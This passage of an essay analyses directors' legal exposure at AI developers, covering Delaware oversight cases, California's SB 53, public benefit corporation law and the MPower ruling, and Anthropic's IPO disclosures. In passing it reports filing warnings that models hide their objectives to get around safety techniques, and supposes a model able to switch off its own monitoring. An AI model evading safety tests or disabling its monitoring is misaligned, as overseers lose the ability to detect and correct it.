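Blue Bell and Boeing both had safety regulators and detailed rules to follow. Judges are much less willing to blame directors for missing an ordinary business risk. In 2009 Chancellor Chandler, who decided the Craigslist case a year later, dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors. The bank had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and shareholders said the board had ignored clear signs of trouble in the housing market. Chandler held that oversight duties exist to catch fraud and illegality, and that directors are not personally liable for misjudging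 an investment's risk.

This limit also protected the directors of SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers broke into its update system and used it to infiltrate thousands of customers, including federal agencies. A Delaware judge dismissed the oversight suit in 2022 because the shareholders could not show bad faith. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* uses the case to warn that, in a similar suit against an AI developer, a judge may treat even a serious technological failure as a business risk unless a law was broken or directors ignored a warning in bad faith.

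An AI disaster could fit either line of cases. If a model helped someone kill people, the harm would resemble Blue Bell's. But if no law had required the developer to test for that danger, its directors would argue that they had merely misjudged a risk, as Citigroup's directors had. Shareholders would then lack their best way to distinguish the case from *Citigroup*. So the D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), which is about companies that use AI tools, seems too optimistic in arguing that directors' oversight duty fills the gap left by missing AI statutes.

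### Whether California and New York supply the missing law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of the risks from using models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework.

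New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's SB 53, which has no such ban.

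SB 53 matters to shareholders because it can turn a company's own safety promise into a legal obligation. A $1 million fine would hardly matter to a company like Anthropic or Alphabet, but directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, even if doing so is profitable. In a post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, Robert Rhee lists knowing violation of the law as a separate kind of bad faith, alongside failures of oversight.

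For example, suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until outside testers have approved its safeguards. It releases such a model, someone uses it in an attack, and the resulting lawsuits cost the company $3 billion. No court has decided a case like this, but the precedents suggest roughly how a suit against the directors would go.

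| What the board did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Never asked for any safety results | The claim could survive, as at Blue Bell, if the judge considers model safety a central legal risk |
| Read that the testers had not approved the safeguards, and released the model anyway | The strongest claim, because the directors knew that the company was breaking its own framework |
| Learned that the testers had approved the safeguards but some staff still objected, and released the model | Probably dismissed as an informed business decision |
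| Received regular safety reports, but executives hid the testers' refusal | Probably dismissed against the directors, though the executives could be liable |

The last row follows from a 2023 McDonald's case, in which a Delaware judge held that officers also have a duty to report serious warnings in their own area. A developer's head of safety could therefore face a claim for keeping bad results from the board.

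SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. If the developer had promised only to "consider" the testers' views, it would not have broken its framework by releasing the model. It could also have weakened the framework before the release, although it would have had to publish the change and its reasons.

### Arguments for applying oversight duties to AI developers

*The Ungovernable Machine* makes the most detailed case for extending the Blue Bell reasoning to AI developers. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes the code or training methods that produce its later versions, with little human review. Without secure logs of those changes, managers may be unable to reconstruct what happened and will have nothing reliable to report to the board. Directors who were told this and approved the system anyway would have a weak defense. Stanford Law School concedes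 that no court has yet treated control of such systems as a central risk of the Blue Bell kind, and that a breach of SB 53 would be only one factor in showing bad faith.

Matera (2026) expects less from the doctrine, arguing in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI does not make the standard stricter. Judges ask whether directors made a sustained effort to monitor the risk, and do not assess the quality of an algorithm. He is writing about boards that use AI, but the same would apply to an AI developer's board. A judge could fault the directors for never reading test results, but would be unlikely to decide whether the tests were good enough.

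The legal scholars Helleringer and Möslein propose a stricter rule, under which directors might have to use AI monitoring tools to count as properly informed. Even if courts adopted this rule, it would fall under the duty of care, so exculpation clauses would usually protect directors from damages.

### Suits against Meta and Alphabet

Meta's directors were the first to face trial on an oversight claim, in a case about privacy rather than AI. Shareholders alleged that the directors had knowingly let Facebook violate a 2012 Federal Trade Commission order, according to The Irish Times' *Meta trial becomes test of board culpability over corporate scandals* (2025). They sought $8 billion. The trial began on July 16, 2025, and the parties settled the next day. The court has since approved a $190 million payment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

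The 2012 order was a specific, binding rule that Meta's shareholders could accuse the company of breaking, and shareholders of AI developers mostly have no such rule to cite. If an AI developer settled with a regulator after an accident and accepted conditions on future releases, its directors would face a greater risk of an oversight suit the next time something went wrong.

The derivative suit against Alphabet's board over its AI training data also rests on existing law, namely copyright and biometric privacy law. Other lawsuits could give shareholders similar grounds to sue. *Corporate Governance 2026* (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have sued AI developers for allegedly launching defective products that led to violence, suicide and addiction. A board that knew about many such complaints and never discussed them would have ignored a warning about both safety and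 the law.

### Which is riskier for directors

Directors face more legal risk from ignoring a documented warning than from acting on it. Shareholders who challenge a pause must overcome the business judgment rule and usually an exculpation clause, but neither protects directors who ignore a danger in bad faith. The Boeing and Meta settlements totaled $427.5 million, while the directors in the Wrigley, Craigslist and Disney cases paid no damages.

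But the risk is small in both cases. Delaware judges quickly dismiss most oversight suits, according to The Irish Times. No shareholder had ever won by arguing that a board provided no oversight at all, Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law*. The Meta case settled, so the limits of directors' liability remain unclear (DLA Piper, 2025).

Directors also have a strong incentive to settle before a verdict. Insurers will often pay if nobody has proved misconduct, but policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing once a court has found it. Delaware law also bars companies from reimbursing directors who acted in bad faith. Losing at trial could therefore bankrupt a director who might have paid nothing by settling.

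Directors, like Cruise's executives, may worry that safety reports will become evidence against them. A Delaware court addressed a similar concern, judging by a November 2026 headline on CLS Blue Sky Blog, "Chancery Says Solid Safety Reporting Is Best Practice, Not Disloyalty Evidence".

Oversight law therefore gives directors a good reason to hear about dangers and discuss them, but a much weaker reason to pause. If a board reads the warnings, questions its staff and rationally decides on a lawful release of the model, shareholders who sue will probably lose, even if the decision proves disastrous.

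## The MPower ruling and the public benefit corporation route

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh profit against the interests of other people. In theory, a shareholder could sue under that duty, claiming that a safety pause was too costly or that a release was too dangerous. Delaware's statute makes both suits very hard to win. The statute allows a board to pause a product at shareholders' expense but does not require the board to do so.

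Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Seventeen businesses filed the paperwork on the first day, according to *M&A Under Delaware’s Public Benefit Corporation Statute* (Alexander, Hamermesh and colleagues, 2014). Weil, a law firm, counts nearly two dozen PBCs that now trade publicly or plan to. Judges had given no direct guidance on the duties of PBC directors until July 29, 2026, when one dismissed a suit over the rescue of MPower Financing, a student lender (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*).

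### What the statute requires

PBC directors have the usual duties of care and loyalty, because general corporation law applies to a PBC wherever the special provisions do not replace it. The charter must name at least one public benefit. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The provisions that matter most for a lawsuit are in Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*:

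- Section 365(a), the balancing duty. The board must run the company in a way that balances shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter.
- Section 365(b), the safe harbor. A director who makes a balancing decision has met their duties to the company and its shareholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The same provision relieves directors of any duty to the public on account of the public's interest in the charter's benefit or in the company's conduct.
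- Section 365(c), on conflicts and bad faith. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. If there is no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of an exculpation clause, unless the charter provides otherwise. The same rule applies when a company wants to reimburse a director's legal costs.
- Section 367, the ownership threshold. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

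The public therefore cannot enforce a duty that exists partly for its benefit, even at Anthropic, whose charter names humanity as the beneficiary. Someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary injury claim against the company.

The statute has no formula for weighing the three interests. In the earlier example, releasing a model had an expected gain of $3.8 billion and an expected loss of $5 billion, of which $3 billion fell on the developer's shareholders and $2 billion on everyone else. A board that counted only its shareholders' losses would release the model.

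A PBC's board has to consider the other $2 billion, but it can decide how much weight to give it. Pausing is the better choice only if the board values each dollar that outsiders lose at more than 40 cents. Two boards with the same evidence could therefore both balance the interests and reach opposite decisions.

### How the law has changed since 2013

| | 2013 | Since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning an existing company into a PBC | Owners of 90% of each class of stock had to agree | No special supermajority |
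| Directors who own stock | Not addressed | Ownership alone is not a conflict |
| Failure to balance, without a conflict | The charter could say that this was not bad faith | Not bad faith unless the charter says that it is |
| Suits that require a minimum stake | Derivative suits | Every kind of suit to enforce the balancing duty |

The last change closed a possible gap. The original wording, preserved in Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), allowed shareholders above the threshold to bring a derivative suit but did not mention direct suits, so someone with ten shares might have argued that a direct suit needed no minimum stake. The current text covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action".

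The 2020 amendments also made it easier to stop being a PBC. According to Cooley, they removed the supermajority requirement for leaving as well as for joining. Shareholders tired of expensive pauses could vote to drop the balancing duty, although under Delaware law the board would have to propose the change first.

### How much stock a shareholder needs

The two thresholds for a listed company, 2% of the shares and $2 million worth, are equal when it is worth $100 million, so the lower $2 million figure applies to every larger one. At Anthropic's offering price of $83:

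- $2 million ÷ $83 = 24,097 shares, rounded up
- 2% × $1.5 trillion = $30 billion

According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), the $1.5 trillion valuation is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive but do not yet own. Section 367 counts only outstanding shares. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion at a price of $96 on the first day of trading. That implies about 13.2 billion shares, and 2% of them would have cost about $22 billion at the offering price. The same page lists 7.58 billion shares outstanding, which would reduce the cost of a 2% stake to about $12.6 billion. The correct count makes no practical difference, because even the lowest of these amounts is more than 6,000 times the $2 million that a plaintiff needs.

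By December 4 Anthropic's shares had risen to about $120, so roughly 16,600 shares were enough to meet the threshold. Shareholders can also combine their stakes. At the offering price, 241 people with 100 shares each would have qualified. A charity concerned about AI safety could buy enough shares to qualify, since the offering alone sold 1.127 billion shares to investors, according to Anthropic (2026).

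The plaintiffs must meet the threshold on the day they sue, and in a derivative suit they must also have owned shares when the board made its decision. If a pause reduced the share price from $83 to $60, a group with 24,097 shares, just enough at the old price, would need 33,334.

The plaintiff would also gain little money. Someone with $2 million of stock in a company worth $1.5 trillion owns about one part in 750,000. If a derivative suit recovered $1 billion for Anthropic, that shareholder's indirect share would be about $1,300. So the plaintiff would need another motive, such as changing the company's policy, or a lawyer hoping for a large fee.

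Smaller shareholders probably keep their other rights. An oversight claim enforces the ordinary duty of loyalty, and a records demand is only a request for information, so neither seems to be a suit "to enforce the balancing requirement". No court appears to have decided this.

### The rescue of MPower

MPower lends money to international students who want to study in the United States. Its debt agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it had failed to raise enough from investors. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered to help. They already held nearly $109 million of the company's debt and 25.5% of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors.

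The day before the deadline, the funds offered $20 million on condition that they could convert their old debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price they later raised to $2.25. MPower's last financing round, in 2021, had valued its shares at $15.50. The conversion would increase the funds' stake to nearly 85% and reduce everyone else's from 74.5% to about 15%.

The board approved the offer the next day but remained free to look for another. Tilden Park's directors did not vote. A committee of three independent directors then hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser to find a deal that would dilute the other shareholders less. It opened MPower's records to possible bidders on March 6 and gave them until March 15 to make an offer.

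According to the shareholders' complaint, the adviser turned away a group of existing shareholders who offered to raise $20 million and never approached obvious candidates such as the student lender Sallie Mae. The company's lawyer and chief executive both recommended a shareholder vote. Owners of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object to the deal and ask for a vote. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a shareholder vote.

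Eleven plaintiffs, who together owned nearly 30% of the common stock, sued that August. They accused the committee of breaching its duties and the funds of helping it do so. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed the whole case before the plaintiffs could obtain any evidence from the defendants.

### Why the directors did not have to get the best price

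When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must try to get the best price reasonably available for shareholders, a rule from the 1986 case *Revlon*. Judges also examine such sales more closely than other business decisions, because even independent directors may have personal reasons to prefer one buyer. Under this "enhanced scrutiny", judges ask whether the directors acted reasonably.

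Cook separated the question of what the directors have to do from the question of how closely a judge should check that they did it. He ruled that PBC directors do not have to pursue the best price, since a duty to consider only price contradicts a duty to balance price against other interests. Leo Strine, who later wrote the Blue Bell opinion, had reached the same conclusion in a 2014 article that Cook quoted.

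Courts may still review a sale of control of a PBC more closely, because the consequences are as enormous as in the sale of any other company and the directors face the same temptations. Cook suggested that under "PBC enhanced scrutiny", a court might examine whether directors had balanced the three interests within a range of reasonableness.

Alexander and colleagues had proposed a version that would protect shareholders better. A judge could check closely whether the directors had obtained the greatest total value from a sale, and defer to them only on how to divide that value between shareholders and the public. Directors then couldn't excuse a poor search for buyers by saying they had been balancing the two interests. Cook cited the proposal but did not adopt it.

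A safety pause does not transfer control of a company, so this part of the ruling would not normally apply to one. But a long pause could leave a developer as short of money as MPower was. Suppose one investor offers $10 billion for control and wants to put the model back on sale immediately, while another offers $8 billion and would let the safety tests finish. An ordinary company's board would struggle to justify taking the lower offer, but a PBC's board could take it if the directors had studied both offers and had no conflict of interest.

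### Why shareholders with nearly 30% lost

The plaintiffs had to allege facts suggesting that the committee fell outside the safe harbor. Cook went through its conditions in turn:

1. Disinterested. The plaintiffs conceded that all three committee members were independent and had no personal interest in the deal.
2. Informed. They also conceded that they could not show gross negligence. Under a stricter test of reasonableness, they would have had to allege that the committee had not informed itself about the three interests it had to balance. They complained only that it should have searched harder for a better deal, which concerned the shareholders' financial interests.
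3. Not a decision that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Cook interpreted this to mean waste, which requires that the company received essentially nothing. MPower had received money it urgently needed.

In a later brief, the plaintiffs argued that the committee had not balanced anything, because no record showed that it had. Cook rejected this because they had not alleged it in their complaint and had no facts to support it. He pointed out that they could have demanded MPower's records under section 220 before suing, but had not. He dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot file it again.

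The claim that the funds helped the directors breach their duties also failed, because there was no breach. An exculpation clause would not defeat such a claim, since it only spares directors from paying damages. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) points out that the PBC safe harbor can therefore protect the other party to a deal as well as the board.

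The plaintiffs had a real grievance, but much of the ruling depended on what they had conceded or left out. Cooley observes that MPower won because the plaintiffs never properly alleged a failure to balance competing interests, not because its records proved that the committee had balanced them. A plaintiff who obtained the minutes before suing might get further.

### What the ruling decided and left open

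| Question | Cook's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Must PBC directors seek the best price when they sell control? | No | Decided |
| Who must address the safe harbor in the complaint? | The shareholders | Decided |
| Does closer review apply when a PBC sells control? | It may | Left open |
| Are directors "informed" if they merely avoid gross negligence? | The plaintiffs lost under either test | Left open |
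| Would the exculpation clause and Delaware's 2025 rules on conflicted deals also have protected the committee? | Almost certainly | Said in passing |
| Can directors without a conflict lose exculpation because they never balanced? | Apparently not | Said in passing, as the defendants had not raised the point |

A later judge could call even the first answer unnecessary to the decision, since the safe harbor was enough to end the case. Practitioners still treat that answer as part of the holding, including Greco and Guarnera (2026) in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*.

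The ruling appears to be final. The usual 30-day period for filing an appeal ended in late August 2026, and none of the law firms' commentaries, the latest from September, mentions one. But the ruling comes from a trial court. The Delaware Supreme Court has not interpreted the safe harbor and could read it differently in another case.

### A shareholder who thinks a pause cost too much

Suppose a listed PBC holds back a finished model that managers expected to earn $4 billion in its first year. A hedge fund with $50 million of stock claims that the board gave too little weight to stockholders' financial interests. The fund would have to overcome the usual obstacles to a derivative suit and then the safe harbor.

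The fund should lose if the minutes show that disinterested directors read the revenue forecast and the test results, considered the people who might be harmed, and decided to wait. Proof that most investors would have preferred a release, or that the model later turned out to be harmless, would not help the fund, and the pause would not count as corporate waste.

An ordinary company's directors would probably also win this case under the business judgment rule. The PBC form mainly changes which reasons directors can safely give. An ordinary board should explain how a pause serves the company's long-term value, whereas a PBC's board can record that the model might kill people and that preventing this is worth a permanent loss of profit.

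A board strongly committed to safety still has to look at the financial forecast and weigh the loss. If a director wrote that the company "does not consider revenue in safety decisions", the fund could quote this as evidence that the board had not balanced safety against revenue.

### A shareholder who thinks a release was too dangerous

Suppose the same board reads that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and lawfully releases it anyway. The directors reason that a rival will soon release a similar model and that the income will pay for safety research. A pension fund with $50 million of stock sues because it thinks the board gave the danger too little weight.

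The safe harbor protects this decision just as well. The directors could even claim the release served the public benefit in the charter. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and commercial success. A board that shared this belief could treat almost any profitable release as good for safety in the long run.

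Cook's interpretation of the last condition also makes this suit harder. Waste depends on what the company receives, and a dangerous model may bring in a lot of money. Releasing a model with a high chance of killing thousands of people might therefore not be waste, although few people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. But MPower's case was about a loan, and a judge might read the statute more literally in a case about danger to the public.

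The pension fund would have a much better claim if the release broke the law and the directors knew it. Knowingly breaking the law is bad faith whether or not the directors balanced the three interests, so the fund would not need to rely on section 365.

### What could defeat the safe harbor

A conflict of interest is the clearest reason a director would lose the safe harbor's protection. Suppose one director runs a company that rents computers to the developer and would lose $3 billion in sales if training stopped. The safe harbor would not protect her vote against a pause, because it applies to each director's decision separately and hers is not disinterested.

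A founder who owns billions of dollars of stock also loses money from a pause, but under section 365(c) owning the stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest. A director does not have a conflict merely because an investor chose them either, as Cook noted about Tilden Park's directors. The same reasoning should apply to directors chosen by a safety-focused trust, such as Anthropic's.

The fund that opposed the release could also argue that the directors lacked information, though this argument is less certain to succeed. Suppose the fund obtains the minutes and finds that the directors spent two hours on revenue and never saw the safety tests. That resembles the evidence against Blue Bell's directors, and it could show that they were not informed. Delaware's 2025 limits on records demands would not prevent the fund from getting the minutes.

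The MPower opinion may create a difficulty for such a plaintiff. Cook wrote that, under the stricter test, shareholders had to allege that directors had not informed themselves "as to the three interests". Read literally, this would protect a board that studied revenue carefully and ignored danger, because it had informed itself about one of the three. That would defeat the purpose of a balancing duty. A more sensible reading is that ignorance of any one interest is enough, but no court has said so.

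A missing record does not defeat the safe harbor by itself. The MPower plaintiffs had no evidence of balancing, but Cook still required them to allege facts showing that there had been none. Lawyers nevertheless advise boards to record their balancing. The law firm Wachtell Lipton warns in *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that choosing the PBC form "is not a free pass". Akerman recommends that minutes show how the directors considered each of the three interests. For a pause, the record could be a single page with the expected loss of revenue, the test results, the people at risk and the reasons for the decision.

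The safe harbor also covers only decisions made by directors. If the board never discusses whether to release a model, it has made no decision for section 365(b) to protect. If the chief executive alone decides to hold a model back, that decision falls outside the wording of the safe harbor, even if the chief executive is also a director. A developer can reduce this risk by having the board review and approve any important pause.

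### Which remedies remain

| What the directors did | Damages | A court order |
|---|---|---|
| Made a decision within the safe harbor | No | No |
| Failed to balance, but had no conflict | Not if the charter has an exculpation clause, unless it treats such a failure as bad faith | Possible |
| Had a conflict of interest | Possible | Possible |

The middle row shows how little PBC directors personally risk. At an ordinary company, directors who knowingly ignore a duty act in bad faith and can owe damages despite an exculpation clause. At a PBC, section 365(c) appears to protect directors who never attempt the required balancing, so long as they have no conflict. PBC directors have broader duties than ordinary directors, but they may be less likely to owe damages for neglecting the additional ones.

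That protection does not extend to an oversight claim, which does not depend on the balancing duty.

A judge could still order directors to reconsider a decision with proper information, but the directors could look at the missing evidence and make the same choice again. A judge is much less likely to order them to sell or withdraw a model, because the judge would then be doing the directors' balancing.

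Even a modest order might come too late. The MPower plaintiffs asked for a faster schedule and Cook refused, so the dismissal came almost a year after they sued. They had waited more than four months after the deal to file, and a plaintiff who sues sooner might get a faster decision. But within a year, a model that a developer held back may become obsolete, or a model it released may already have caused harm.

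PBC status creates another possible basis for the securities suits described earlier. A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, including the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress and factual information about the results. If a developer reported that every model had passed its safety tests when one had failed, investors who bought shares afterward might sue for fraud. The safe harbor would not help the defendants, because it covers directors' balancing decisions, not false statements.

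### Whether directors have too much discretion

PBC law is a weak tool for forcing companies to be safe. The public cannot sue, shareholders can seldom win, and directors rarely have to pay damages. Anthropic evidently did not think the form was enough by itself, because it added a trust that can elect most of the board. It describes the form as a "baseline" that permits directors to balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests.

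Harvard law professor Jesse Fried is skeptical for a different reason. He and Idan Reiter have studied companies that let guardians of a mission override investors, and he argues that OpenAI's conversion to a PBC does not solve the underlying problem, according to Fortune (2026). On this view, the balancing duty matters less than who can choose and remove the directors.

Corporate lawyers mostly welcome the discretion. Simmerman and colleagues say disinterested and informed boards should have "significant protection and flexibility". Greco and Guarnera regard section 365(b) as a business judgment rule written into the statute. These lawyers have reason to like a ruling that favors boards, because boards are their clients. Simmerman's firm, Wilson Sonsini, is listed on the cover of Anthropic's registration statement.

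But there is also a good safety argument for the discretion. A stricter balancing duty would help the hedge fund as much as the pension fund, because directors must balance shareholders' financial interests along with two other considerations. If judges reviewed whether a board had given enough weight to danger, they would also have to review whether it had given enough to profit. Investors who had lost billions of dollars in a pause would have more reason to sue, and more money to spend on it, than investors worried about harm to other people.

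A company that wants a stronger commitment can write one into its charter. The charter could treat a failure to balance shareholder and public interests as bad faith, which would expose directors to damages but would also help investors sue over a pause they thought had cost too much. A rule that put safety above profit for certain decisions would avoid that drawback, and OpenAI has adopted one for safety and security.

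## Anthropic: what a listed safety-focused developer has told investors

When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it warned that it might hold back its products. By the time it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, it had withheld one model as too dangerous for general release, taken two others offline for almost three weeks on the government's orders, and replaced an earlier promise to pause with a set of goals. Investors who lose money in a future pause will start by comparing that pause with what the company told them before they bought.

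### What Anthropic said about holding back models

Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) puts the full document at about 240,000 words. Meta's risk warnings ran to only 15,600 words when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

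The disclosure most relevant to a safety pause covers how Anthropic releases its models. Before each release, staff test whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case and, depending on the results, may delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. Anyone who bought shares after that disclosure would struggle to argue that they expected every finished model to go on sale.

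Anthropic also used the cover page to tell investors about its balancing duty. A hedge fund that later complained about lost revenue could hardly say it had expected the board to consider only profit.

Other warnings bear on a pause less directly:

- Safety work may fall behind. Mills reports that Anthropic's models may improve faster than the company can develop and test safety measures for them.
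- Tests may become less reliable. Some models have become better at getting around safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.
- Insurance may not cover a disaster. Nolan also reports that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity. That gives directors a financial reason to pause, because the company would bear the uninsured loss.
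- Politicians may retaliate. Anthropic's views on safety could provoke a political backlash or disproportionate regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

Anthropic warned that opponents may use its public statements about AI risk against it in court, as Chakravorti notes. The warning is realistic, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. After an accident, injured people and shareholders could quote that figure as evidence that he knew the danger. If shareholders sued over a pause instead, Anthropic would quote it in its defense.

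### Whether Anthropic could afford a pause

Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for signs that stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit revenue. This matters because of Anthropic's fixed costs. Mills reports that the company has committed about $750 billion to computing. Some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain payments could trigger defaults on others.

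Sharma suggests that, before approving a launch, boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives enough figures for a rough model. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, its adjusted operating margin was 11%, and it had $131 billion on hand before the offering.

- Quarterly costs: 89% × $16.8 billion = about $15 billion
- Time the cash would last with no revenue at all: $131 billion ÷ $15 billion = almost nine quarters

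Delaying one new model would cost far less than this, because customers could keep using the older ones. The offering raised about $92 billion before underwriters' fees. But computing bills will grow, so a pause of a year or more could still seriously damage the company.

These figures would help shareholders who sued over a reckless release more than those who sued over a pause, because directors could not easily claim that a 90-day delay would have ruined the company.

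### Who can replace the directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of five trustees who are supposed to have little financial stake in the company. It holds a special share that generally lets it elect a majority of the board. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, describes a more complicated arrangement. The trust directly elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes for those seats through another special share, called Class F. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a board committee that the founders will probably control has to approve the nominee.

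Public investors would lose every contested election to the founders, even if they all voted together. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the company warned them about this.

At most listed companies, a hedge fund that objected to a pause could buy shares and campaign for new directors. At Anthropic it can only persuade the board, sell its shares or sue. The control structure does not limit its right to sue, including its right to enforce the balancing duty if it owns at least $2 million of stock. But a derivative suit would be hard, because the fund would have to show that four of the seven directors could not fairly consider its complaint. Directors chosen by trustees with little money at stake are unlikely to have a conflict of interest over a pause.

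The trust's rules are much harder for outsiders to enforce. Sharma reports that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing to enforce the trust agreement, and must keep that stake throughout the case. If the relevant voting shares are the 7.58 billion listed on Google Finance's page, a 10% stake would have cost about $63 billion at the offering price. Nobody who first bought in the offering could qualify before November 2027.

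The trust is also a limited check on the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust cannot control everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Those everyday decisions include whether to release a model. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final judgment on risk assessments and the resulting plans. The board and the trust need to approve the risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses much of the same risk.

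Under this arrangement, a release that relies on rivals' behavior needs the board's approval, but the chief executive and the officer could apparently decide on a pause by themselves. Oddly, the pause would then fall outside the safe harbor unless the board also approved it.

### Liability for the share offering

Anthropic faces two kinds of securities claim. Rule 10b-5 covers what its executives say at any time, and section 11 of the Securities Act covers its registration statement.

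| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Irrelevant to the company's liability | Intent or serious recklessness |
| Silence | Enough if the rules required the company to state the fact | Not enough by itself |
| Forecasts | No statutory protection in a first offering | Often protected |
| Who can sue | Investors who can trace their shares to the offering | Investors who bought or sold while the falsehood affected the price |
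| Cause of the loss | The company must prove that something else lowered the price | Investors must prove that the falsehood cost them money |
| Final time limit | Three years after the offering | Five years after the violation |

The company's liability under section 11 is close to strict. Directors, underwriters and the executives who signed the registration statement can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. An exculpation clause would not protect the directors.

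Liability under section 11 depends on whether the registration statement was accurate when it took effect. The Securities and Exchange Commission declared it effective on November 18, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) came one day earlier, so the October wording matters for section 11 only if it remained after the amendments. If a model fails its tests in January and Anthropic delays it, the failure does not make the November statement false.

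An undisclosed test result from before the offering would be different. Suppose a developer lists on the same terms as Anthropic and states in its filing that tests of its next model have raised no serious concerns. A week earlier, its safety staff had found that the model could switch off its own monitoring but had not yet told the chief executive. In January the company reveals the result and delays the model, and the shares fall from $120 to $70.

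Under Rule 10b-5, the chief executive's honest ignorance might defeat the claim. Under section 11 it would not help the company. But section 11 damages start from the offering price at most, so someone who bought at $120 could recover only $83 − $70 = $13 a share. If every registered share qualified, the total would be:

1.127 billion × $13 = $14.7 billion

With about 13 billion shares outstanding, the fall would have erased roughly $650 billion of market value, so the damages would be just over 2% of the loss. The company could reduce them further by proving that a general sell-off in technology shares caused part of the fall.

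A developer that finds a serious problem just before listing therefore has a strong reason to disclose it or postpone the offering.

Buyers also have to trace their shares to the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Slack had listed its existing shares directly, so 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones could trade from the first day. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 250,000 shares and could not show which kind he had. The Court ruled unanimously that section 11 covers only registered shares, and the Ninth Circuit later ordered the dismissal of his case.

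Tracing is easier after an ordinary offering because early investors and staff usually promise not to sell for about six months, so most or all of the shares on the market during that time come from the offering. Anthropic announced that it also sold unregistered shares in a private placement that closed on the same day. Once those shares and the insiders' shares reach the market, brokers will hold them in bulk with the registered ones, and a new buyer may be unable to tell them apart.

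Early buyers therefore have the best section 11 claims, but they have no loss while the shares trade above $83. If a scandal lowers the price in 2028, many shareholders at that point may be unable to trace their shares.

A Delaware company can also limit where shareholders sue. In *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld charter clauses that send section 11 cases to federal court. Companies can also keep disputes over directors' duties in Delaware courts. These clauses affect how convenient and expensive it is to sue, but they do not prevent a suit.

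### When a warning helps and when it misleads

Judges created a rule, known as "bespeaks caution", that a forecast is not misleading if the same document contains specific warnings about what could make it wrong. The rule can protect forecasts even in an initial public offering.

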